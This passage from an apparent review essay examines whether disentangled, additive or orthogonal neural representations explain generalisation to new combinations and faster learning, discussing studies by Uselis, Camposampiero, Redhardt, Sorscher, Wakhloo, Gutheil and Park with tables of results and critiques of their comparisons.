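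The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.9 between transfer accuracy and the mutual information gap, a disentanglement score that measures how much more information the most informative unit carries about a variable than the second most informative. The correlation is calculated from only four splits, and with four points from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, a correlation at least this strong in either direction occurs about one time in ten. The gap is also a different quantity from the penalty in the bound, so even a reliable correlation would test the bound only indirectly.

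### Five thousand vision models

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained more than 5,000 vision models to report the variables in images from six data sets and counted an answer as correct only if every variable was right.

They also controlled how new the test combinations were. Their similarity index, c, sets the minimum number of variable values that a test image shares with its closest training image. If images vary in shape, size and colour, c = 2 means that the training set may lack a small blue cube but includes small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects. With c = 1, some of these pairs are missing too. With c = 0, the test includes new values, and with c = 3 it contains only familiar combinations.

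Nearly all models were perfect on familiar combinations, but none could extrapolate at c = 0. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites and 3DShapes, most models were close to 100 per cent at the easier intermediate levels but did poorly at c = 1.

This helps explain why earlier studies got conflicting results. A network that treats "small cube" as a single unit can still pass at c = 2, because it was trained on small cubes in other colours. The c = 2 test therefore can't distinguish a representation that separates all three variables from one that mixes two of them. Only the stricter test requires the network to treat shape and size separately.

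Camposampiero and colleagues then built separation into the network. One design used an entire separate network for each variable. A cheaper design, the Attribute Invariant Network, gave each variable its own first layer and shared most of the rest. The table compares both with an ordinary network, ResNet-18, on new combinations in four of the data sets:

| Data set | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
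|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers raised accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across all the data sets. They added at most 16 per cent more parameters, so network size is unlikely to explain the gain. Training the ordinary models for up to 240 times as many steps did not produce a similar improvement.

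The design that uses fewer resources guarantees less independence between variables than its name suggests. Camposampiero and colleagues prove that labels for one variable never alter another variable's first layer, so a colour label, for instance, cannot change the shape layer. But the shape layer still receives the whole image and can respond to colour. If the training set contains no blue triangles, blue is a reliable sign of a circle, and a network trained only on shape labels can learn to use it. They accept that neither design ensures complete independence, and both designs still made many errors.

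### Locating a failure

Researchers can find which part of a network causes errors by giving its later stages the true values of the variables. This removed the errors in Schott and colleagues' experiment, so the encoder had caused them. The decoders tested by Montero and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues failed even with the true values, so those errors arose in the decoders. The experiments with missing squares suggest that one network can have both problems.

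The choice of withheld data determines whether an encoder can use one variable as a shortcut to another, and whether a decoder has ever produced the necessary parts of an output. It also determines whether the test requires a model to separate the variables at all, since similarity to the training images is enough to pass when only one small combination is missing.

Disentangling the variables is therefore enough only if they stay separate for new inputs and later stages can use that separation. The encoders in these experiments often put unfamiliar combinations in the wrong place, which weakens Bernardi and colleagues' assumption that combinations new to a readout are a good proxy for combinations that are really new.

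## Whether generalisation to new combinations requires the structure

Separate directions don't guarantee generalisation to new combinations, but they might still be necessary for it. Experiments alone can't establish this, because nobody can test every possible system. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues published a proof for systems that learn in a particular way.

### Three requirements and what follows from them

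In the theorem, a fixed encoder maps each condition to a point in activity space, and a separate linear readout decodes each binary variable from that point. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains the readouts on some of the conditions.

Uselis and colleagues also specify which training sets are valid, since no readout could learn about shape from triangles alone. A valid set contains either one more than half of all the conditions, or a starting condition and every condition that differs from it in one variable. Both kinds appeared in the earlier example with six variables. With only shape and colour, any three of the four conditions meet both definitions.

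The system must then meet three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, the readouts assign exactly that combination to some region of the activity space.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any valid set classify every condition correctly, including the ones missing from the set.
- Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities at every point.

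Transferability implies divisibility, so a system that meets the last two requirements meets all three. Uselis and colleagues prove that a system can meet all three only if its activity is additive and the directions for different variables are at right angles. The converse follows from the sufficiency derivation given earlier, so in this setting the geometry and this kind of generalisation are equivalent.

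The proof can be illustrated with red and blue triangles and circles. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and the proof scales each readout so that the training points nearest the boundary score +1 or −1. If the training set omits the blue triangle, the red triangle is the only triangle left, so it must be one of the nearest points and have a shape score of exactly +1. Each of the other conditions is the only example of its shape in some other valid training set, and stability makes the readout the same for all of these sets. Both triangles therefore score exactly +1 and both circles exactly −1, so the shape score does not depend on colour.

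The shape weights lie along the shortest line from the red triangle to the segment between the two circles. Suppose this line ended at a mixture of the red and blue circles. By stability, the reverse step would lead from the red circle to a point on the segment between the two triangles. The two endpoints would add up to the same vector as the red triangle plus the red circle. The colour readout gives those two red objects a total score of 2, and any blue in the endpoints would make their total lower. So the endpoints contain no blue, and the line runs from the red triangle to the red circle.

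The same argument applies to the blue objects. The weights are the same, so changing the shape moves the activity by the same vector for both colours, which makes the activity additive. Changing the colour leaves the shape score unchanged, so the colour direction is at right angles to the shape direction.

### Correct answers need less structure than identical probabilities

The bent square with k = 0.5 shows how much this conclusion depends on stability. A widest-margin shape readout trained on every condition except the blue triangle has weights (1, 0.2, 0.4) and a threshold of 0.2. Relative to the threshold, the three training conditions score 1.2 or −1.2 and the blue triangle scores 0.4, so the readout classifies all four correctly. By symmetry, the same is true for a colour readout and for the other three training sets.

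The bent square therefore meets the first two requirements without being additive. It fails only on stability. If the training points score ±1, the blue triangle scores 0.33 when the training set omits it and 1 when the set includes it. For any k, the score of the omitted condition is (1 − 2k²) / (1 + 2k²), with its sign reversed if the correct answer is negative:

| Bend k | Parallelism score | Score of the omitted condition |
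|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without noise, these arrangements need a parallelism score of only a little over a third to classify every omitted condition correctly. Under the kernel theory, a heavily mixed code can also get the sign of every new sum right. Correct answers therefore don't require perfect structure, but this family of arrangements does need some, because the tetrahedron misclassifies every omitted condition.

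Uselis and colleagues defend stability by arguing that retraining on another suitable set should not turn a "cat" into a "dog". Retraining never does this in the bent square, where it changes only how confident an answer is. Their better argument is that without stability, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to some conditions, which makes classification less robust. A condition that scores 0.33 is three times closer to the boundary than the training points are, so noise causes more errors there. They regard exact stability as an idealisation that real systems may meet only approximately.

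Stability also depends on how one compares the readouts. If a boundary can separate the data, the weights keep growing during training and all the probabilities approach 0 or 1. The four readouts for the bent square would then agree about all four conditions. The theorem still excludes the bent square because its proof fixes the scale of the readouts and requires them to agree at every point in the space, including points that no object produces.

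Uselis and colleagues give further examples in which linear readouts identify every combination correctly without additive structure. In these examples, a sum of one vector per value explains only 32 to 83 per cent of the variance.

### One training history, one chosen layer

Right angles are necessary only because every valid training set must work. Suppose the activity is additive, but the shape direction is (1, 0) and the colour direction is (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to it. A shape readout trained on every condition except the blue circle has weights (0.5, −0.5) and threshold 0, and classifies the blue circle correctly. If the training set omits the blue triangle instead, the weights are (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.71. The blue triangle lies at (0.29, −0.71), so this readout misclassifies it as a circle.

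An animal or network has one training history, and an oblique arrangement may happen to suit that history. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge a related gap between their theory, which fixes the encoder and retrains the readout on many different sets, and practice, where an encoder is usually trained once on a single data set. The result also depends on the learning rule, because a learner that reconstructed the missing condition by vector addition would succeed with either training set.

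The theorem covers only linear readouts and counts any nonlinear stages as part of the encoder, so it describes only the last layer before the readout. If the encoder includes the whole network, the conclusion is almost automatic, because a network that classifies shape and colour correctly, with equal confidence for every condition, has outputs that form a perfect square. The theorem doesn't require any earlier layer to have that geometry, so it is compatible with a thoroughly mixed code in, say, the prefrontal cortex.

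### How additive existing encoders are

Uselis and colleagues also surveyed trained vision networks, including the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO networks, which learn from images alone. The test images came from three data sets with four to seven variables each. In one, animals vary in species, size, texture and background.

For each value of each variable, the researchers averaged the activity over all images with that value. They calculated R², the proportion of the variance in the activity explained by sums of these averages. The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the data set. On each data set, every trained encoder scored higher than the random network.

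Before computing R², they kept only the part of the activity that linear readouts for the variables use, and rescaled it to have equal variance in every direction. Rescaling stops one strong variable from dominating the score, but it makes middling scores hard to interpret. In one of their illustrations, a two-dimensional representation with no information about the second of two variables still scores 0.56 after rescaling, because the averages explain one direction and the other is noise.

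The angles between variables are closer to the theorem's prediction. Uselis and colleagues took the direction from each variable's overall mean to the average for each value, and calculated absolute cosines between these directions:

| Comparison | Trained encoders | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Values of different variables | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |
| Values of the same variable | 0.53–0.55 | also higher than across variables |

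Training therefore moves the directions for different variables closer to right angles. Some overlap remains beyond chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of one of the CLIP models, would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. In the earlier worst-case calculation with six binary variables, a cosine of 0.12 was enough to reverse a readout. These cosines also differ from the parallelism score, because a direction averaged over the other variables does not show whether the direction for shape changes with colour.

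Encoders with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. In the main analysis, the researchers trained the readouts on 10 per cent of the combinations, but the correlation held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. It also held when they used CLIP-style models' own text descriptions as readouts.

Some of this correlation is built into the method, because the same readouts determine both the accuracy and the part of the activity used to calculate R². If each readout's scores depend only on its own variable, the readouts transfer perfectly and the activity they use is automatically additive. Calculating R² from the full activity would avoid this problem, but it would also include activity unrelated to the variables.

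Supporters of the separation view can point out that the encoders have part of the predicted structure, and that those with more of it make fewer mistakes. Sceptics can reply that the encoders generalise to many new combinations although sums explain only about half of the rescaled activity, and that the correlation between structure and accuracy flattens where accuracy is close to its ceiling. The theorem doesn't settle this because it describes perfect generalisation with perfect stability, which none of the encoders achieves. The survey could test the separation view if a graded version of the theorem gave the minimum structure needed for, say, 90 per cent accuracy.

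### Networks that generalise through scale and coverage

Redhardt and colleagues trained ordinary networks with no built-in separation between components and examined the ones that generalised. In their main family of tasks, each module is a matrix of weights, and a task combines a few modules in certain proportions. The combined weights define a small network. The trained network receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the small network's outputs.

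The descriptions took six forms. Some listed the components directly or in words, while others scrambled them nonlinearly or consisted only of example inputs and outputs. As mentioned earlier, a linear decoder could recover the components from the networks that generalised. The table gives the figures for five of the six forms, with 16 modules and up to three per task. All values are R²:

| Task description | Components decoded from the description | Components decoded from the third hidden layer | Performance on held-out tasks |
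|---|---|---|---|
| Components listed directly | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled by shuffling intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A negative R² means that the decoder did worse than always guessing the average. The components were harder to decode from networks that generalised poorly. When Redhardt and colleagues varied the amount of training data, decodability accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variance in generalisation. In networks that received the components directly but failed to generalise, the components became harder to decode in deeper layers.

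The relationship between decodability and success was weaker in four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues asked them for unusual combinations, such as an animal that has food for eyes and wears a particular item of clothing. Decodability accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variance in success across types of prompt.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that the components must be decodable from a network that gets nearly all tasks right, provided that different tasks rarely have the same answers. The proof allows the decoder to be nonlinear, so the evidence for linear decodability comes from experiments.

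Linear decodability is weaker than an abstract geometry. The tetrahedron already shows this for ordinary decoding, but Redhardt and colleagues scored their decoders on held-out tasks, which is a stricter test. Even success on that test is compatible with strong mixing. Suppose shape s, colour c and size z each take the values +1 and −1, and six units respond with

(s, c, z, sc, sz, cz)

A linear decoder with a constant term has seven unknowns here, and any seven of the eight conditions determine them. For shape, the only solution gives the first unit a weight of 1 and ignores the other units, so it also decodes the eighth condition perfectly. But the shape direction changes with colour and size, and the parallelism score is only 0.11.

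The decoding results therefore don't show whether a network's activity must have an abstract geometry to generalise to new combinations. Activity in the successful networks could form a nearly perfect cube, or it could be a strongly mixed code from which a decoder can extract each component given enough examples. Either parallelism scores or decoders trained on only a few tasks would distinguish the two.

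Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well. Generalisation was worse if a module never appeared in training, appeared only rarely, or belonged to a group that never appeared with the others. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes shortcut learning as one consequence of training data that fail to cover the modules.

### Generalisation before strong structure

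In their 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues measured the geometry directly as coverage increased. They trained image networks to report two variables and varied how many combinations of values the training set contained. Using four times as many images of the same combinations still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. Adding combinations had a much larger effect:

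| Share of combinations in training | Decoding after training on all combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Little |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Beginning to emerge |
| Over 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most data sets | R² above 0.8, cosines between variables below 0.1 |

At moderate coverage, the networks classified most unseen combinations correctly before their activity became strongly additive. Partial success therefore doesn't require the full structure. Networks with accuracy above 90 per cent did have strongly additive activity, as supporters would expect. The networks' last stage was linear, so the 2026 theorem applies to the layer that Uselis and colleagues measured.

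However, when coverage is high, a network can more easily succeed because the test images resemble the training images, as in the earlier tests that withheld a single combination. The accuracy figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best point in training. To separate the effects of coverage and geometry, they would need to compare networks with the same training set but different amounts of additive structure.

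### Removing a nonlinearity

Yang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that change the geometry inside a trained network. DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 both use the GELU nonlinearity, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit. In each network, the researchers replaced the GELU just before the layer of interest with a function that returns its input unchanged, then ran the network again and measured the resulting activity. This raised or preserved the parallelism score. If their transfer formula holds, linear probes should also transfer better.

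The tests in Gemma covered 18 concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, each represented by 80 pairs of words with the same meaning. The concept directions became more parallel for all 18. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average.

This agrees with the formula, but removing a nonlinearity can also change the strength of the signal and the noise, so the improvement in angle may not explain the whole gain.

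The experiment also measures only what a researcher's probe can extract from the altered activity. It doesn't show whether Gemma handles language better afterwards, or whether DINOv3 becomes more useful for recognising new combinations. The rest of each network learned to work with the GELU in place, so removing it could impair the model's own behaviour while helping the probe. A test of necessity would have to make the opposite change, as in the rotation test proposed earlier, and measure the network's own performance.

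### Signal strength and causal emergence

Other properties of a representation can predict generalisation. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four networks to identify the rule behind a row of three pictures. Each of the 40 rules applied a relation, such as "constant", to an attribute, such as shape. They withheld five rules at a time, so a network might learn "constant number" without encountering "constant shape". They then tested whether two rows that followed the same withheld rule produced more similar activity than two rows with different rules.

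The clouds of points that the rules formed in activity space accurately predicted the error rate. The most important property was signal, the squared distance between the centres of two clouds relative to their spread. Differences in signal best matched the differences in generalisation between types of relation. Arithmetic relations had the weakest signal and the most errors in three of the networks, although their clouds had relatively many dimensions. High dimensionality was therefore not enough for good generalisation, which counts against any simple version of the case for mixing.

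Signal strength doesn't replace parallelism as an explanation. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the error depends on the product of the two, so each matters more when the other is high. The test used by Shang and colleagues also requires little parallelism, because it compares examples of the same rule with one another and never transfers a direction learned for one attribute to another.

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) propose a different predictor, causal emergence. It measures how well a summary of a system predicts the summary's own future, compared with the total predictive information in the system's separate parts. For example, the centre of a flock may predict the flock's direction better than the individual birds do.

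Their network predicted the next step of ten-dimensional signals generated by three-dimensional systems. It had a recurrent stage with fixed weights, a trained layer called a bottleneck, and a linear readout. It could predict new rotations of familiar systems and systems it had never encountered. A version without the bottleneck learned the training signals but did not generalise. Trained networks with greater causal emergence tended to generalise better.

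Rajpal and Goodman conclude that a low-dimensional bottleneck is necessary for this task. But removing the bottleneck also removes the only stage before the readout that can learn, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of few dimensions from the benefit of learning. The network did best when the bottleneck was as wide as the ten-dimensional input, although activity there occupied only about three dimensions. The study also tested new rotations and new systems, which are different from new combinations of familiar values. Causal emergence can be high whether or not the variables have separate directions.

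## Whether the structure speeds the learning of new tasks

A system may eventually learn a new task well without learning it quickly. Claims about speed need their own measure, such as the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given accuracy, or the accuracy after a small, fixed number of examples. By the counting argument, which leaves out noise, ten labels can replace a million when a task depends on one encoded variable. When the examples are noisy, a few of them give only a rough idea of where the boundary lies.

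A pretrained network with an abstract representation will usually learn a new task faster than an untrained network, but its extra training could explain the difference. To attribute the faster learning to the geometry, researchers need to compare it with a network that has a different geometry but the same information, training and size.

### Learning a category from one or five pictures

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) analyses a simple learner. For each of two categories, the learner averages the neural activity for the examples to form a prototype. It then assigns a new picture to the category with the nearer prototype. A single downstream neuron can make this assignment if its weights equal the difference between the prototypes and its threshold lies at their midpoint.

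The pictures in a category form a cloud of points in activity space. After m examples of each category, the error on new pictures from category a is approximately Φ(−SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ½ × [ Δ² + (Rb²/Ra² − 1)/m ] / √( 1/(mD) + Ob/m + Oa )

Here Ra and Rb are the radii of clouds a and b, and Δ² is the squared distance between their centres divided by Ra². D is the participation ratio of cloud a, which is roughly the number of dimensions in which its pictures vary. Oa and Ob measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

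The term with the two radii makes errors more common in the larger cloud. With one example per category, a trained network choosing between prairie gentians and plumbago recognised the gentians 87 per cent of the time and the plumbago only 44 per cent. More examples shrink this bias and most of the noise, but not Oa, because it comes from the new pictures.

If the clouds are equally large and don't vary along the line between their centres, the ratio is ½Δ²√(mD). Tripling the number of dimensions then helps as much as tripling the number of examples. For Δ² = 0.5, the errors are:

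| Dimensions D | Error after 1 example | Error after 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 35 | 7% | 0.05% |

Sorscher and colleagues estimated about 12 dimensions for macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT) and about 35 for a trained image network. High dimensionality helps because a new picture's distances to individual examples vary less when there are more dimensions. However, this dimensionality, D, describes variation among pictures of one category, whereas the argument for mixed selectivity depends on the number of ways a readout can split the conditions.

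Sorscher and colleagues took a network that had learned 1,000 categories and tested it on pairs drawn from 1,000 others, such as coatis and numbats. The prototype learner was 92.0 per cent correct after one example of each and 98.6 per cent after five. With five examples, it averaged 56 per cent when it used the responses of an untrained copy of the network and 66 per cent when it used raw pixels. The untrained copy was the same size and received the same pictures, so the gain over it came from training. Training changed the signal, the dimensionality and the overlap together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

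In recordings from macaques, accuracy after five examples was 69 per cent for area V4 and 84 per cent for IT. A difference in the number of recorded sites would explain little of this gap. By Sorscher and colleagues' sampling formula, going from 88 to 168 sites raises the signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 per cent when D is 12. But the two areas may also differ in how much they encode about the objects.

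Similar learning speeds can have different geometric causes. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy came from the distance between clouds across human visual cortex, but from dimensionality across most layers of artificial networks.

### Where this theory parts from abstraction

The theory partly agrees with the case for separate subspaces. Triangles vary in colour, so colour widens the triangle cloud. If the colour direction overlaps the shape direction, Oa and Ob increase and the learner makes more errors. Making the two directions orthogonal removes this overlap.

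The formula, however, doesn't depend on whether the directions are parallel. In the tetrahedron, triangles vary along (0, 1, 1) and circles along (0, 1, −1), while the line between the two centres runs along (1, 0, 0). The overlap is zero, as in the square, even though the parallelism score is 0. The theory predicts no disadvantage for the tetrahedron because it assumes that the learner's examples come from the whole category and can therefore include both colours. Shang and colleagues based their analysis of relational rules on the same theory.

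### Two rules and the same few examples

Suppose, as before, that a learner has labels for only one red triangle and one red circle, which fit both the shape rule and the XOR rule. Without noise, a prototype learner that reads the square is 100 per cent correct if the rule is shape and 50 per cent correct if it is XOR. A learner that reads the tetrahedron is 75 per cent correct under either rule, because it can only guess about blue objects.

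The comparison changes if the sample contains one example of each of the four conditions, because the labels now distinguish the rules. The table shows the approximate accuracy of the prototype learner when each of the three units has independent noise with σ = 0.5:

| Arrangement | Shape, 4 examples | XOR, 4 examples | Shape, 20 examples | XOR, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 94% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
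| Bent square, k = 0.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| Tetrahedron | 92% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The square is now only two points ahead on the shape rule. So with two variables, abstraction greatly reduces the number of examples needed only if the sample leaves out some conditions. Any small sample will leave out most conditions when there are ten variables.

### Tasks that share their variables

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, developed a theory for this larger problem. Each task divides a space of continuous variables with a flat boundary, and the learner again uses differences between average activity. After p examples, the error averaged over all such tasks is

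error = (1/π) × arctan √( π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

These definitions come from a preprint by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024). The correlation c is the sum of the squared covariances between neurons and variables, divided by both the total variance of the neurons and the total variance of the variables. PR is the participation ratio of all the activity. The factorisation f is highest when the variables have orthogonal directions of equal strength, and s is high when there is little noise along those directions.

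Only the first term under the square root shrinks as p grows. Correlation and dimensionality therefore matter most when examples are few, while f and s set the error that remains however many examples the learner sees. For ten equally important variables without noise, the formula gives these errors:

| Examples | All directions at right angles | Every pair of directions at cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
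| 10 | 29% | 39% |
| 100 | 12% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 31% |

Orthogonal directions help from the start, but the advantage is greatest late in learning. The error that remains with overlapping directions is partly due to the simple learner, since a linear readout fitted by least squares could separate them. However, Wakhloo and colleagues found that the errors of a stronger linear classifier correlated closely with those of their learner in every data set they analysed.

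The formula also shows how interactions between variables slow learning. Suppose the activity contains d variables of strength 1 and M interactions of strength k, all at right angles. An interaction such as shape times colour is uncorrelated with either variable, so f stays at its maximum of 1 even if the parallelism score is 0. But the learner gives each interaction a small random weight, which adds noise. It therefore needs (d + M·k⁴)/d times as many examples to reach a given error as it would without interactions.

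With two variables, the tetrahedron needs 1.5 times as many examples as the square. Ten binary variables have 1,013 interactions, and the cost can be much larger:

| Strength of every interaction, k | Examples needed, relative to no interactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 102 |

The formula is only approximate for binary variables, but the pattern supports the compromise that Bernardi and colleagues proposed. Interactions hardly slow the learning of simple rules at k = 0.2, which is about where XOR accuracy and CCGP balance for ten variables, but they slow it a hundredfold at full strength.

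### Why the best code changes with experience

Wakhloo and colleagues prove that the code with the lowest error is disentangled, whatever the number of examples. The variables should not all have equal strength, however. A variable that varies little in the world affects few of the correct answers, so the best code gives it little weight until there are enough examples to learn its role. If ω is the variance of a variable in the world, the variance of the activity that encodes it should be proportional to

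ω / (2pω + π × the sum of all the ω)

For two variables with variances of 4 and 1, the best code gives the weaker one 33 per cent as much variance as the stronger one after one example, 67 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after a hundred. The best code therefore starts with few effective dimensions and gains more with experience. Chung explains in John (2026), *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, that simple representations let a learner pick up the most important features quickly.

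This seems to contradict the finding of Sorscher and colleagues that high dimensionality helps when examples are few, but in both theories extra dimensions reduce the error if nothing else changes. In the theory of Wakhloo and colleagues, however, a code can't gain dimensions without also changing its correlation with the variables, and early in learning the loss of correlation raises the error more than the extra dimensions reduce it.

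To test these predictions, Wakhloo and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. They measured how well linear readouts could solve tasks about each rat's position and velocity. The readouts and the rats both improved rapidly over the first four sessions, and readout error accounted for about half of the variance in the rats' performance from session to session.

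Factorisation rose throughout learning. In the first four sessions, total dimensionality fell and correlation rose, which didn't fit the theory's prediction for a code that is already good. Wakhloo and colleagues attribute this mismatch to a starting point far from the optimum. After the fourth session, dimensionality rose and correlation fell, as predicted.

The rats' behaviour and neural geometry changed over the same sessions, so these data can't show that better factorisation made learning faster. A more informative test would be to measure factorisation before training and see whether it predicts how many trials each rat needs. The theory covers only tasks that a flat boundary in the space of variables can define, which excludes XOR.

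### Earlier evidence from networks

An early test used visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from six candidates. Van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, trained reasoning networks on representations that earlier networks had learned. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), they observed that disentangled representations can lead to faster learning from fewer samples.

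*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with images of 3D shapes, and again the benefit appeared only when samples were few. The reconstruction loss of the network that supplied the representation was the best predictor of performance, and lower losses went with better reasoning. A network that reconstructs images more accurately has usually kept more information about them, so the representations may have differed in content as well as format. This could also help explain why *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found no reliable saving in examples.

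Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied the reuse of whole computations by training recurrent networks on up to 15 tasks. In one task the network had to remember a direction and respond towards it, and in another, respond in the opposite direction. The networks stored the direction for both tasks in the same ring of stable activity patterns. Even large networks without noise shared patterns in this way, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

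Driscoll and colleagues report that, after an initial phase of learning, networks recombined these shared dynamics to learn new tasks quickly. Attributing the speed to sharing would require a comparison with an equally large network that had the same training but separate dynamics for each task. Shared dynamics also differ from parallel coding directions because they concern how activity changes over time as well as how it encodes a variable.

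Riveland and Pouget (2024) tested recurrent networks on tasks they had never practised. The networks received written instructions, encoded by a pretrained language model, and were on average 83 per cent correct. Activity for related tasks was arranged similarly in the language model and the recurrent network. But the instructions contained the rule for each task, and the language model had already learned from a great deal of text, so a network that receives only an arbitrary cue for each task has less information as well as a different geometry.

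Goudar and colleagues (2023) measured speed more directly. They trained a recurrent network on a long series of problems, each with new pictures and arbitrary responses, and it learned later problems faster. The network reused a low-dimensional subspace of activity, so each new problem required smaller changes in connection weights. The study compares earlier and later stages of one network, which differ in amount of training but not in size. The smaller weight changes do suggest how reusing the subspace could reduce the number of trials needed, whereas a correlation between geometry and speed would not suggest a mechanism.

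### A bottleneck that forces separation

Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of examples. Their network has a layer of several groups of units, and only the most active unit in each group can fire. They prove that if the groups match the variables in number and size, and a linear readout of this layer solves enough different linear tasks perfectly, each group must encode exactly one variable, which is disentanglement in the strict sense.

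In the main experiment, five variables with between three and nine values each gave 5,400 combinations, which a fixed random network scrambled into the input. Gutheil and colleagues trained the bottleneck network on 50 tasks. They then trained new classifiers on a further task, using either the bottleneck or the scrambled input. The table gives the area under the curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

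| Labelled examples | New combinations, scrambled input | New combinations, bottleneck | Unseen pair of values, scrambled input | Unseen pair of values, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.993 | 0.737 | 0.987 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| 4,400 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

Training on 100 examples from the bottleneck gave better results than training on 4,400 from the scrambled input. The advantage was smaller with images of coloured shapes. On an unseen pairing of shape and colours, the bottleneck scored 0.794 after 100 examples and 1.000 after 1,000, compared with 0.562 and 0.938 for raw pixels.

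The comparison was fair in some respects. The scrambled input contained all the information about the variables, and Gutheil and colleagues tuned the size and settings of both classifiers in the same way. But training was very unequal, because the bottleneck network had already learned from five million labels (50 for each of 100,000 inputs). The new tasks were also linear, like those it had trained on.

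A better comparison would train an ordinary network on the same 50 tasks without the bottleneck. Johnston and Fusi found that ordinary training on enough tasks also produces abstract representations from which new classifiers learn quickly, so the bottleneck may add little.

The test with an unseen pair is also easier than it looks, because the bottleneck network was trained on inputs from all the combinations, about 18 per combination on average. The pair was new only to the classifier. With 4,400 examples, the classifier that read the scrambled input scored 0.917 on both its own training examples and the unseen pair, so its errors came from difficulty learning the task at all rather than from a failure to recombine familiar values.

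### When new items miss the shared map

These theories assume that the representation stays fixed while a readout learns. Networks often learn by adjusting all their weights, and a well-organised representation may then help less. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received arbitrary city codes, not coordinates. A network trained on all seven tasks still developed a map of the world from which a linear readout could recover each city's position.

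Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network further on questions about them. If all seven tasks use the map, learning a new city's position through one task should help with the other six. After training on angles, performance on the new cities improved across all the tasks. After training on distances, the network could answer only distance questions about them.

Training on two tasks at once often worked worse than training on the better of the two alone when one of them was distance, although it should work at least as well. A position readout fitted to the original cities made errors almost ten times larger on the new Atlantic cities when the further training included distance. The location of the new cities did not cause these errors, because a network that learned about them from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others.

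All the networks in this comparison started from the same trained model, and each task supplied 100,000 examples about the new cities, so differences in pretraining or the number of examples can't explain the result. However, an answer about an angle may give different information from an answer about a distance. Park suggests that further training on distance stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use.

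The experiment tested new items rather than new tasks, and it measured transfer after a fixed amount of training rather than the number of examples needed. It still shows a gap in the argument that a representation's geometry speeds learning. A linear readout can find the same map in a network before either kind of further training, but the map doesn't determine whether learning will extend it to new items. Park found one partial predictor: tasks that produced similar representations when networks learned them separately tended to help each other more.

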